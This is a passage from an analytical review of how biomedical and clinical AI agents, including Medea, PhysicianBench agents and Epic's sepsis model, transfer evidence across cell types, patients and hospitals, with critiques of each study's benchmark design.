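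In the main test, Medea had to choose the best target from five candidate genes for a given disease and cell type. Sui and colleagues built 2,400 such questions from 29 cell types and five diseases: rheumatoid arthritis, type 1 diabetes, Sjögren's syndrome (an immune disease that dries out the eyes and mouth), hepatoblastoma (a childhood liver cancer) and follicular lymphoma. A gene counted as correct if it was significantly more or less active in that cell type in the disease and the Open Targets database listed genetic or drug-related evidence for it. Each of the four wrong genes failed at least one of these conditions.

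The table shows how often GPT-4o, working alone, named a wrong gene. The last column gives Medea's largest lead over any of five language models, and that model may not be GPT-4o.

| Disease | Questions | Wrong answers from GPT-4o alone | Medea's largest lead (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rheumatoid arthritis | 420 | 49.1% | 45.9 |
| Type 1 diabetes | 600 | 80.0% | 23.3 |
| Sjögren's syndrome | 360 | 65.3% | 33.0 |
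| Hepatoblastoma | 180 | 76.1% | 15.0 |
| Follicular lymphoma | 840 | 75.5% | 19.8 |

On type 1 diabetes, GPT-4o did no better than picking one of the five genes at random, which would be right 20% of the time. Medea running on GPT-4o was 12.1 points more accurate, or about 32% at most, so roughly two out of three genes it named were wrong. The study excludes abstentions, so this accuracy covers only the questions Medea answered.

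The result for each cell type is based on about 60 questions. For naive CD4 T cells in rheumatoid arthritis, Medea beat GPT-4o by 21.7 points, or about 13 questions. It gained 28.9 points for myeloid dendritic cells (which show fragments of microbes to T cells) and 21.1 for effector memory CD4 T cells, but little or nothing for naive B cells and natural killer cells. For Kupffer cells, the liver's resident immune cells, accuracy in hepatoblastoma "doubles" from 7.0% to 13.6%. That increase is about four more correct answers, and 13.6% is still below the 20% expected from guessing.

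Sui and colleagues attribute the gains to context verification. The test can't establish that, because Medea also had tools, data and a literature search that the bare models lacked. One of those tools queries Open Targets, which supplied one of the two conditions for a correct answer. Another contains gene profiles that its makers computed from the same rheumatoid arthritis and hepatoblastoma datasets that Sui and colleagues used to set the other condition. Using these sources isn't cheating, since a human researcher would consult them too, but it gives Medea an advantage unrelated to checking the cell type.

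A correct answer also doesn't show that Medea used the cell type. If the four wrong genes have no known link to the disease, an agent can pick the right one from the disease alone. A more direct test would keep the five genes and the disease the same, change the cell type to one with a different correct answer, and count how often the agent changes its choice. It would also measure the rate of silent coarsening, meaning how often a wrong answer would have been right for the broader group. Sui and colleagues don't report this rate for Medea or the models it outperformed.

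Medea's results depended on which tool it used. When Sui and colleagues restricted it to PINNACLE, a model that represents proteins differently in each cell type, it did best on the three immune diseases. With TranscriptFormer, whose gene profiles are specific to both the cell type and the disease, it did better on the two cancers. This may be because cells change so much in tumours that a profile that isn't specific to the disease is a poor guide, but the study didn't test that.

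### What each part of Medea contributes

Sui and colleagues also ran parts of Medea separately on the target questions (an ablation). GPT-4o alone abstained in only 1.8% of analyses and named a wrong gene in 69.2%, averaged over the five diseases. The literature module alone abstained most of the time, because few papers discuss drug targets for one specific cell type. The preprint reports the module's abstention rate as 77.6% in the results and 79.1% in the introduction, and Mishra repeats the higher figure.

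The two parts fail in opposite ways. GPT-4o answers almost everything, so a biologist who trusted it would spend money testing the wrong genes. The literature module abstains so often that it leaves the biologist most of the work. The full system was generally the most accurate and abstained least. On type 1 diabetes, though, at least two in three of its answers were wrong, so it should arguably have abstained more often. The ablation didn't include a version of Medea that lacked only the context check, so the check's separate contribution is unknown.

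Nearly all of Medea's advantage over CellVoyager, another biological agent, seems to come from 135 analyses that CellVoyager started but didn't complete. Of the 420 arthritis questions, CellVoyager lost 165 to errors while preparing the data and completed 120 of the other 255. Across those 255, Medea was 2.1 times as accurate, with a lead of 30.3 points (roughly 58% against 28%). The ratio of 255 to 120 is also about 2.1, as expected if the incomplete analyses explain the gap. On the 120 that CellVoyager completed, it chose genes about as well as Medea, which led by only 0.8 points.

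The task was also outside CellVoyager's intended purpose, which is to reproduce analyses from scientific papers. It reads only the output of the latest block of code, so it can easily lose information about a cell type named ten steps earlier.

Medea's developers designed and ran all of these tests. The five language models they compared Medea with (GPT-4o, o1-mini, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) date from 2024 and early 2025. Current models with the same tools might do much better, with or without Medea's checks.

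### Gene pairs in cancer cell lines

Medea's next test concerned synthetic lethality, in which a cell survives the loss of either of two genes but dies, or grows much less, when it loses both. If a tumour has lost one gene through mutation, a drug against the other can kill the tumour and spare healthy cells. The effect often depends on a cell's other mutations, so losing the same two genes may not harm every tumour.

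Sui and colleagues took their answers from a laboratory screen of seven cell lines, which are cells that researchers keep growing in dishes. Three lines came from breast tissue (two cancerous, one not), two from tongue cancers and two from lung cancers.

The preprint's abstract counts 2,385 analyses, which fits three runs over 265 lethal pairs and 530 harmless ones, although the methods section gives 1,855.

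Medea's lead over the weakest language model ranged from 8.7 points in CAL33, a tongue cancer cell line, to 21.7 points in MCF7, a breast cancer cell line. The text of the preprint gives these leads but not the accuracies. On either count, at least two-thirds of the pairs were not lethal, so an agent that always answered "not lethal" would be right at least two-thirds of the time.

This test provides little evidence about whether Medea keeps to the cell line in the question. To make the harmless pairs, Sui and colleagues swapped in genes that had shown no lethal interaction with the original genes in any of the seven lines. An agent could ignore the cell line, judge only whether a pair is ever lethal, and get every question right. A better test would include pairs that are lethal in one line and harmless in another.

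Some of Medea's own tools also use data that is broader than the question. One calculates, across 1,320 cell lines, whether cancer cells that depend on the first gene also tend to depend on the second. The result describes cancer cells in general, so using it to answer a question about MCF7 is a form of coarsening, and the coarsening is silent if the report doesn't mention the 1,320 lines.

Medea, running on GPT-4o, abstained in up to 141 analyses (5.9%) where one of the language models answered incorrectly. Sui and colleagues report that it abstains when the measurements are weak or when the pathways and experiments don't support the interaction.

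### Predicting which patients respond

In the third test, Medea had to predict whether patients' bladder cancer would respond to atezolizumab, a drug that helps the immune system attack tumours. It based each prediction on the patient's clinical details and tumour gene activity. The test covered 298 patients who had received the drug, with three runs per patient, for a total of 894 analyses.

Tumours with many mutations respond more often on average, but the response also depends on whether immune cells have inflamed the tissue around the tumour. Sui and colleagues sorted 217 of the patients by both:

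| Mutations | Tissue around the tumour | Patients | Responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many | Inflamed | 33 | 15 (45%) |
| Many | Not inflamed | 64 | 25 (39%) |
| Few | Inflamed | 23 | 2 (9%) |
| Few | Not inflamed | 97 | 16 (16%) |

GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to predict a response whenever a tumour had many mutations. Only 40 of those 97 patients responded, so the models were wrongly treating a trend that holds on average as a rule for every patient. In one case that Sui and colleagues describe, both models predicted that a woman with an inflamed tumour would respond. Medea's literature module also leaned towards a response because of her mutation count, but its analysis module predicted none. The panel adopted the analysis module's prediction, and her cancer did progress.

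Medea's accuracy was up to 23.9 points higher than that of the language models. Sui and colleagues describe GPT-4o and Claude alone as close to random chance. If that means about 50%, Medea scored about 74% at most. Predicting that nobody responds would be right for 159 of the 217 patients, or 73%. That prediction wouldn't help a doctor decide which patients to treat, so accuracy alone is a poor measure here.

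Much of Medea's information came from COMPASS, the same lab's model for predicting responses to immunotherapy. Sui and colleagues report that Medea corrected up to 50.9% of COMPASS's errors in a patient group. A coin toss would correct about half of them, and the figure doesn't count any correct predictions that Medea overturned.

### Evidence from yeast and from unfamiliar cells

In July 2026, Zitnik Lab's *An AI agent for therapeutic reasoning across biological contexts* (2026) announced a later version of this work. The lab used Medea to scan 238,046 gene combinations for synthetic lethality, to see whether it could find the weaknesses that DNA-damaging treatments exploit. The announcement doesn't give a success rate. Mishra describes a check against an unpublished screen of the whole yeast genome, and considers it the best evidence that Medea's gains reflect biology and not answers leaked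 into its training data. No model could have memorised an unpublished screen. But yeast is single-celled and has no T cells or tumours, so success there wouldn't show that Medea keeps to a human cell type.

Another approach is to predict what happens when a researcher switches off a gene or adds a drug, without doing the experiment. Testing whether such a prediction holds in a new cell type requires leaving all data from that cell type out of training and comparing the model with a simple guess. Suppose that switching off one gene raises another's activity by 10, 12 and 14 units in three known cell types. The simple guess for a fourth is the average, 12. A model that predicts 13 when the true value is 11 does worse than the average. But if the true value is −5, the average is far off, and a model that predicts −5 has learned something about the new cells. A benchmark can't reveal whether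 a model has learned this if most of its genes behave alike in every cell type, because the average will also score well.

*BioByte 163*, by decodingbio, reports Tahoe Therapeutics' claim that Rhaister, its simple model that uses only summary statistics from each experiment, matches or beats the leading "virtual cell" model, STATE, on the field's standard benchmarks. The company also says Rhaister predicts about as well as one half of an experiment's data predicts the other half, which would leave little room for improvement on those benchmarks. These are the company's claims about its own product, and predicting the effect of a new drug in a familiar cell is a different test from predicting the effect of a familiar drug in a new cell.

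Giving a model the right data doesn't guarantee that it will use them. *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026), also from the Zitnik Lab, adapts Medea's target questions by supplying the gene-activity data along with the disease, cell type and candidates, so the model can't choose a dataset for the wrong tissue. Zitnik Lab (2026) announced BioMirage in October, a set of four tests that show which inputs drive a model's predictions, and reported that biological reasoning models often don't use their biological inputs. Such a model could receive data on naive CD4 T cells and still answer from what it learned about T cells in training.

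Thomas describes a related failure in a model that predicted enzyme functions from 22 million examples. Its developers kept training and test data separate and checked three predictions in the laboratory. A microbiologist, Valérie de Crécy-Lagard, later found hundreds of errors. In one, the model predicted that an *E. coli* enzyme makes mycothiol, a substance *E. coli* doesn't produce. She noticed the problem because she had studied one of the enzymes for more than a decade.

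### From cells in a dish to patients

Some researchers want agents to go beyond the original setting. In *Large Language Model Agent for Modular Task Execution in Drug Discovery*, Ock, Meda and colleagues (2025) asked their agent, AgentD, what a combination of cancer drugs would mean for solid tumours compared with blood cancers. The researchers preferred its answer to GPT-4o's because it used a paper's findings to explain how the combination might overcome resistance in solid tumours. The reference answer says only that the combination "could potentially" do so. They were therefore crediting AgentD for a plausible hypothesis, which is useful for deciding what to test next, but the comparison contains no evidence that solid tumours respond.

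*Put the Lab in the Loop* describes Robin, an agent from the research lab FutureHouse and its university partners. Robin looks for existing drugs that might treat a given disease. Humans name the disease and run the laboratory experiments that Robin proposes. For dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of impaired vision, Robin identified two drugs that, in isolated human cells, acted on a mechanism behind the disease.

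Those experiments used human cells, so their results don't have to be carried over from another species. They also tested the drugs directly, whereas Medea's target questions only compare an agent's choice with existing records. But the experiments measured changes in cells, not whether a person can still read. The formula for applying a trial's results to a new population requires the same outcome to be measured in both settings, and adjusting for age or cell type can't turn a change in cells into a measure of eyesight.

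For a patient to benefit, enough of the drug must reach the back of the eye, it must act there as it did in the dish, and correcting the mechanism must slow the loss of sight. Because the drugs already exist, doctors may know much about their safety, but that knowledge comes from other patients, perhaps at other doses. A slow disease might also require years of treatment. Only a trial in people with the disease, with vision as the outcome, can show whether either drug works.

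## Do clinical agents apply evidence to the patients it fits?

Once trials have shown that a drug works, a guideline may recommend it, usually for people with a particular diagnosis, age or level of risk. An agent advising on a patient has to check the patient's record against those criteria. It can state the guideline correctly and still recommend the drug for someone the guideline doesn't cover.

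### Contextual errors

Li, Reis and colleagues (2025) use the term "contextual error" for advice that looks appropriate from the medical record but is wrong because the model missed or misunderstood something about the patient or the situation. Their preprint, *One Patient, Many Contexts*, gives examples involving medical specialties, geography and patients' circumstances. *Nature Medicine* published a later version in February 2026 as *Scaling medical AI across clinical contexts*.

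In the first case, a patient with a rare disease has both nerve and lung symptoms. A neurologist looks for a neurological cause and a lung specialist looks for a lung disease, but neither considers that one disease could explain both. A model trained on data from one specialty could make the same mistake.

The geographical example is isoniazid, a drug that helps prevent tuberculosis. The World Health Organization recommends it for people with HIV in places where tuberculosis is common, even if they don't have active disease. An agent that gives the same advice in a country where tuberculosis is rare has ignored a condition in the recommendation.

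The last patient arrives at an emergency department with severe symptoms. She never followed up a referral to a cancer specialist. Reminding her to make the appointment, the usual response, won't help if she lives far from the clinic, has no childcare or can't take time off work.

These errors need different remedies. The isoniazid error is a wrong transfer, and an agent could avoid it by checking whether the recommendation applies in the patient's country. The rare disease error is mainly one of diagnosis. In the emergency department, the record may not mention childcare or transport, so someone has to ask the patient. A count of "contextual errors" would therefore include, along with wrong transfers, many errors that have nothing to do with where a finding holds.

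### Context switching

Li and colleagues propose "context switching", in which models adjust their reasoning to the specialty, population or available data while they answer, without retraining. For instance, a model that normally classifies a tumour from tissue slides would use laboratory values and clinical notes if no slides were available. In a system of several agents, a supervising agent would read the request and pass parts of it to specialised agents. One might extract the patient's history, another interpret her test results and a third write a summary for her or her doctor.

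The paper is a Perspective, an article that sets out a view, and reports no experiments. Its examples are imagined, and the first and last describe mistakes human clinicians make. It explains what context switching should achieve and how engineers might build it, but doesn't show that any existing system does it reliably.

*Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* suggests that giving models clinical information about a patient improves their diagnoses on average but sometimes makes them worse. Adding this information to medical images raised the number of correct diagnoses from 134 to 302 out of 1,260 (10.6% to 24.0%), but it also turned some correct diagnoses into wrong ones. The models often relied on the text even when it was vague, and didn't mention specific features of the image. The study used older models, such as ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.0.

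A model can also change its advice when it shouldn't. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions—But For Whom?* (2025) reports a case presented by Isaac Kohane, one of Li's co-authors, about a short boy with low growth hormone. GPT-4 recommended treatment when a researcher told it to take the view of a children's hormone specialist, but gave a scientific justification for refusing when told to take the view of a health insurer's representative. An insurer may have its own coverage rules, but the evidence that the hormone would help the boy is the same in both roles. This is a single anecdote about an old model, but it shows why a developer would have to specify which differences should change the advice, such as the local rate of tuberculosis, and which should not.

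### Knowing a guideline and using it

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, tested ten models on 1,536 items in Chinese. Some items only require recalling a guideline, while others require applying one.

| Task | What the model receives | Items | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline questions | A multiple-choice question about a recommendation | 319 | 97.5–99.7% |
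| Explicit cases | A stated clinical question and the facts needed to answer it | 852 | 29.2–65.8% |
| Laboratory reports | A full report, limited background and no stated problem | 365 | 18.2–44.7% |

For the cases and reports, physicians divided the expected answer into weighted criteria. They linked every medical claim to a passage in a guideline, textbook or similar source, and checked that the source applied to the patient in the case by comparing details such as age range, other illnesses, units of measurement, country and document version. A model earned points for each criterion it met, but got none for an item if it made any error on a list of dangerous errors.

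One of the laboratory cases concerns the risk of liver scarring in a patient with fatty liver disease. Doctors often estimate this risk with the FIB-4 index, which combines age with a platelet count and two liver enzymes, AST and ALT:

$$\text{FIB-4} = \frac{\text{age} \times \text{AST}}{\text{platelets} \times \sqrt{\text{ALT}}}$$

A hypothetical 70-year-old woman has an AST of 35, an ALT of 36 and a platelet count of 250. Her FIB-4 index is 70 × 35 ÷ (250 × 6), or about 1.6. Guidelines commonly advise further tests above 1.3 for people under 65 but only above 2.0 for older people, because the index rises with age. A model that calculates 1.6 and applies the 1.3 cut-off has wrongly used the threshold for younger patients. Failing to calculate the index when the values are available is a different error, although both may lose points.

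Zhao and colleagues scored each stage of the laboratory cases separately. On average, the models earned 77% of the points for identifying the relevant information and 39% for calculations. They did better at applying evidence to the patient (37%) than at matching the results to published evidence (17%), which seems odd.

The scoring rules probably explain much of this. To earn the points for matching, a model had to name a supporting source, usually a Chinese guideline, but the prompts asked only for an interpretation of the case. So a model could reach the right conclusion about the patient and still lose these points. The prompts may also have lowered the score for recommending next steps (16%), since a model asked to interpret a report might not propose any. Zhao and colleagues defend the source requirement because a named source lets a doctor check the advice. That is a good reason to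 want citations, but omitting them when the prompt didn't ask for them doesn't show that a model used the wrong evidence.

The listed dangerous errors, which include misusing a threshold, were also uncommon. In the laboratory cases, the models avoided about 95% of the penalty points, so their low scores came mostly from what they left out. In a test of two models, longer answers tended to score higher, by about 6 percentage points per 1,000 characters.

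No physicians took the benchmark, so nobody knows how a good doctor would score. The three physicians who graded a sample of answers disagreed most about whether a model had applied the evidence correctly. The benchmark is also tied to a particular setting, since its laboratory reports come from patients in China and an answer based on equivalent international guidance may have received no credit.

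In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026) make a closer comparison by testing both recognition and use of the same recommendations. They extracted 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines and had a language model write a conversation for each one in which a clinician follows it.

In the recognition test, a model reads the conversation, identifies the recommendation and names the guideline. In the adherence test, the researchers cut the conversation off just before the clinician uses the recommendation, and the model writes the next reply. A separate language model judges whether the reply agrees with the guideline. The table shows four of the eight models.

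| Model | Recognised the recommendation | Named the guideline | Followed the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5% | 29.7% | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6% | 13.2% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 7.9% | 41.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.4% | 5.3% | 21.8% |

Llama 3 8B recognised almost exactly as many recommendations as GPT-5 but followed only about a third as many. The gap between recognising and following recommendations was wider for the 6,632 where a mistake could cause severe harm or death within hours or days. All eight models recognised a larger share of these than of the full set but followed a smaller share.

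Part of the gap comes from the design of the tests. In the recognition test, the recommendation is already in the conversation, and it's easier to recognise a rule than to recall it. A model may also lose the point for adherence if it first asks the patient a sensible question. But the judge was sometimes too generous. One guideline recommends tebentafusp, a specific immunotherapy, for advanced melanoma of the eye, and the judge accepted an answer from GPT-4o that mentioned only that immunotherapy or targeted treatments might be options.

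A more basic limit is that the recommendation fits the patient in every conversation. Tan and colleagues can therefore detect a model that fails to use evidence where it applies, but they would give full marks to a model that followed every guideline for every patient, whether or not it was suitable.

### An agent with a real patient's record

The models in both benchmarks received the relevant text and wrote an answer. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had to find the facts themselves and then act on them. Its 100 tasks come from real consultations in which a family doctor had asked a specialist for written advice. Each task runs on a working record system with a real patient's record, with names removed and some values altered. The agent can search diagnoses, test results, prescriptions and notes, and can prescribe drugs, order tests and make referrals.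 A task takes 27 tool calls on average.

The researchers divided the tasks into 670 checkpoints, such as calculating a risk score correctly or ordering the right dose. An agent completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint. They ran twelve models three times each, including these:

| Model | Tasks completed in one run, on average | Tasks completed reliably across three runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 28% |
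| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.3% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (best open-source model) | 18.7% | 6% |
| Grok-4.20 | 5.3% | 1% |

The agents are better at individual steps than these figures suggest. A task has 6.7 checkpoints on average, so an agent that passed each one 89% of the time, independently of the others, would complete about 46% of tasks. Real checkpoints aren't independent, because an early mistake often causes later ones. A hospital still can't ignore the failed steps, since one wrong dose may harm a patient even if the agent gets every other step right.

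Averaged across the models, 50% of failed checkpoints tested clinical reasoning, 19% tested actions, 18% documentation and 12% data retrieval. Reasoning may account for the largest share partly because more checkpoints tested it. Liu and colleagues looked more closely at GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 and found that outright wrong conclusions were rare. The agents usually came close to the right answer but left out something the physicians required, such as a dose, a monitoring plan or a warning. In many of the failed actions, the agent had written the right action in its notes but never placed the order.

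One of the less common wrong conclusions shows how an agent can apply sound evidence to the wrong patient. The adrenal glands make the hormones cortisol and aldosterone. In primary adrenal insufficiency, the glands themselves are damaged, so patients often lack both hormones and take fludrocortisone to replace the aldosterone. In secondary adrenal insufficiency, the pituitary gland no longer stimulates the adrenal glands to make enough cortisol, but they still make aldosterone. These patients don't need fludrocortisone, and it can cause high blood pressure, low potassium and fluid overload.

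A 69-year-old woman who takes hydrocortisone to replace cortisol wrote to her clinic about fatigue, unstable blood pressure, a fast heartbeat and a poor appetite. Her list of diagnoses described her condition only as "adrenal insufficiency, unspecified". The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, searched her record and found a telephone note that it called "very informative". The note described "known secondary adrenal insufficiency" and attributed it to long-term steroid eye drops and opioids.

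The agent then wrote a plan stating that she most likely had the primary form and should start fludrocortisone. It based this on high renin (which rises when the body needs more aldosterone), potassium near the top of the normal range and sodium near the bottom. That pattern can point to primary disease, but she was also taking valsartan, a blood pressure drug that can itself raise renin. The agent had also retrieved her aldosterone level, which is usually low in primary disease but was not low in her case.

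Medical records contain mistakes, so an agent may be right to question a recorded diagnosis. A careful doctor who doubted this one would point out the disagreement and test for primary disease before treating it. The agent listed confirmatory tests but recommended starting fludrocortisone immediately. In its summary, it presented primary disease as established and called the absence of the drug a "critical gap".

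The agent used a correct rule, fludrocortisone for primary disease. The agent also had the note that should have stopped it from applying the rule to this patient, so a better search would not have helped. Liu and colleagues use the run to illustrate all four of their categories of failure, because the agent also left the recorded diagnosis code out of its answer, failed to order a referral it had mentioned and repeated the wrong diagnosis in its final document. Applying the rule to a patient it didn't fit was the most dangerous part of the run, but their categories don't count such errors separately.

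### Copying the solution to an earlier case

Many agents keep a memory of past tasks and look up similar ones before they act. Suppose an agent treats a patient with primary adrenal insufficiency and stores the case as "fatigue and high renin: start fludrocortisone". The next patient with fatigue and high renin will match that record even if she has the secondary form.

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested how agents use memories of past tasks. One of the three agents they tested, EHRAgent, turns a clinician's question into code that searches health records. Before answering each of 2,392 questions, it retrieved the four most similar past questions and the code it had used for them. The main experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and started with 100 stored examples.

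| What the agent keeps in memory | Correct answers | Records in memory at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Only the original examples | 16.9% | 100 |
| Every new task | 13.0% | 2,411 |
| New tasks that a language model approves | 31.4% | 1,881 |
| New tasks that it answered correctly | 38.9% | 1,012 |
| The same, with unhelpful and rarely used records deleted | 42.9% | 248 |

The agent did worse when it stored everything than when it stored nothing new. Xiong and colleagues found that when a new question closely resembled a stored one, the agent's output tended to resemble the stored output. This helps when the stored code is right, but when it's wrong, the agent copies the mistake, stores the result and may copy it again, which the researchers call error propagation.

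A correct record can also mislead an agent. Suppose an agent has stored code that counts the patients who received a drug at any point in their hospital stay. If a doctor then asks how many received it on the first day, the agent might reuse that code because the two questions look so similar, and the count would be too high. Xiong and colleagues use the term "misaligned experience replay" for records that look relevant but are poor guides to the new task.

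The results roughly indicate the size of each problem. Keeping only correct answers, instead of everything, raised accuracy by 26 percentage points. Deleting records that had repeatedly failed to help with later tasks added about 4 more. Most of these records were probably right for their own task but wrong for others, since the agent was already keeping only correct answers. The 4-point gain is therefore the experiment's closest measure of wrong transfer.

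Xiong and colleagues used the dataset's answer key, in place of a human checker, to identify correct answers. When a language model checked them instead, deleting unhelpful records raised accuracy only from 31.4% to 32.0%, and deleting rarely used ones as well lowered it to 29.5%. A clinical agent would seldom have an answer key, because doctors may not learn for months whether a treatment worked. The experiment also doesn't measure how often an agent would copy one patient's treatment to another, because EHRAgent stores code for searching health records and doesn't store treatment decisions.

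Some agents turn past cases into general rules. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) point out in *More Memory, Worse Agents* that a rule that worked for one task may depend on conditions that are absent from the next. Deleting a bad rule may not get rid of it permanently, because the agent can learn it again from records of other tasks where it applied the rule.

Their alternative is to keep the original records, write fresh guidance for each task and discard that guidance afterwards. They compared this with other kinds of memory, using three models and three simulated environments: household chores, online shopping and school science experiments. Fresh guidance beat stored rules in all nine combinations of model and environment. With Llama-4-Scout, for example, the success rate on the science tasks was 30.6% with fresh guidance and 18.9% with stored rules. Other methods did slightly better than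 fresh guidance in two of the nine combinations.

None of these tasks involves health records, and Wang and colleagues describe their evidence that bad rules lead to more bad rules as correlational. Still, the design would suit medicine. The rule "Start fludrocortisone for high renin" omits the word "primary", much as a trial summary can omit participants' ages. An agent that has kept the full case can recheck the diagnosis before using the treatment for another patient.

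### Telling wrong transfers from other errors

A wrong prescription alone doesn't reveal why an agent made it. A researcher can find out by supplying the missing rule or fact and checking whether the agent still makes the error. For a patient with secondary adrenal insufficiency who receives fludrocortisone, the possible explanations include these:

| Type of error | What went wrong | How to check |
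|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The agent believes that the drug suits both forms of the disease | Ask it for the rule without mentioning a patient |
| Retrieval | It never found the note that says "secondary" | Read its search log, or give it the note |
| Missing information | Nobody recorded which form she has | Check whether it asks or orders a test |
| Wrong transfer | It knows the rule and has the note but still recommends the drug | Supply both and see whether the error remains |

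*HealthContradict* uses this kind of check for biomedical questions. When Llama 3.1 8B, a small general model, had answered wrongly, it was still wrong in 66.5% of cases after receiving a correct passage. When it had answered correctly, a misleading passage made it change to a wrong answer in 58.7% of cases. For Meditron3-8B, a medical version of the same model, the rates were 38.3% and 31.9%. But the misleading passages are misleading about the question itself, whereas in a wrong transfer the source is accurate but describes different patients. A model that is good at rejecting false statements could therefore still apply an accurate finding to the wrong patient.

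*Skill-guided agentic reasoning enables longitudinal synthesis of myeloma records at expert-level concordance* tests AI systems on questions about years of records from patients with myeloma, a blood cancer. Systems that retrieved selected passages reached the same performance limit as systems that received the whole record. Written protocols for clinical reasoning raised that limit, but for the longest records they helped only when an agent carried them out step by step. The systems were therefore limited by how they used the evidence rather than by how much they had, though the improvement doesn't show how many of their earlier errors came from applying evidence where it didn't fit.

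Zhao and colleagues can show that a model has learned guidelines in general, but their multiple-choice questions and cases cover different material, so a model that fails the liver case may never have learned the cut-off for people over 65. Tan and colleagues test both recognition and use of each recommendation, which reduces this problem, but they include no patients for whom the recommendation would be wrong. The logs from PhysicianBench show whether an agent retrieved the deciding fact. Someone would have to read each run's log to count the wrong transfers, and also test whether the agent had learned the rule, since it had no medical literature to consult.

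A direct test would use pairs of patients who differ in one deciding feature, such as whether a disease is primary or secondary, after confirming that the agent knows the rule for each. An agent that prescribes fludrocortisone to everyone would then treat half the patients correctly, but would never get both patients in a pair right. Zhao and colleagues recorded the population, specimen, units and threshold to which each piece of evidence applies, so they already have much of the material for such a test. They could change a patient's age so that a cut-off no longer applied, and count how often the models still used it.

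## What has happened when clinical AI moved to new hospitals, countries or users?

More than half of American hospitals and health systems use Epic Systems' health record software. In 2018, Epic released a model that warns of sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and is often fatal. The model calculates a new risk score from each patient's record every 15 minutes, and a high score triggers an alert. Unlike an agent, this predictive model can't search for evidence, answer questions or order tests. Hundreds of hospitals were using it before independent researchers had adequately tested it.

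Epic reported a c-statistic of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model at three sites (0.5 is chance). Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and got 0.63. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18%), of which 843, about one in eight, involved sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis (67%). Doctors had already begun treating many of the patients it caught. It identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 stays it flagged.

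At least part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes from how each side tested the model rather than from Michigan's patients. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to that of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and they removed scores that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that the two sides defined sepsis differently. The original model also counted antibiotic orders as a sign of sepsis, so it was partly detecting what a doctor already suspected. Epic disputed the study, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

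On average, later tests elsewhere gave results close to Michigan's. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combines results covering 922,754 cases and reports a c-statistic of 0.65. Its heterogeneity index of 99.7% means that nearly all the variation between hospitals reflected real differences rather than chance. In a study of nine hospitals, described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. This may be because very sick patients can show the signs of sepsis without having it.

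### The second version of the sepsis model

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model that a hospital can retrain on data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tracked the new version's performance over 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, all of which had retrained it first. To compare the systems fairly, the researchers found the score cutoff at each one that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

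| Health system | C-statistic | Score that catches 60% of cases | Share of alerts that are right | Share of sepsis that begins in the emergency department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 39% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 44% |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 72% |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 60% |

The new version of the sepsis model beat the old one at every site. The old version's c-statistic ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the sites. But a hospital can't copy another's alert threshold. If Michigan adopted Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, and if Emory adopted Michigan's threshold of 14, its staff would face many more alerts. The model probably does better at Emory and MetroHealth because more of their patients arrive with sepsis already developing, which is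 easier to spot than sepsis that begins during a long and complicated stay.

The 60% figure also excludes some patients. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, and Wong, Currey and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If they are counted as missed, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's cases. A hospital with a slower laboratory would have to exclude more patients, even if its patients were identical.

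None of the four systems used the model as Epic delivers it. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested that version on 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston. Judging each stay by its highest score (for sepsis patients, the highest in the eight hours before onset) gave a c-statistic of 0.86, with 6 false alerts for every true one. Checking every hour whether a high score was followed by sepsis within eight hours gave a c-statistic of 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. The second method is closer to a nurse's experience, because alerts arrive one at a time and nobody knows yet which stay will end in sepsis. Hospitals often silence repeat alerts to spare their staff. With an eight-hour silence, the c-statistic fell to 0.53, hardly better than chance, probably because an early false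 alarm blocked alerts just before sepsis began.

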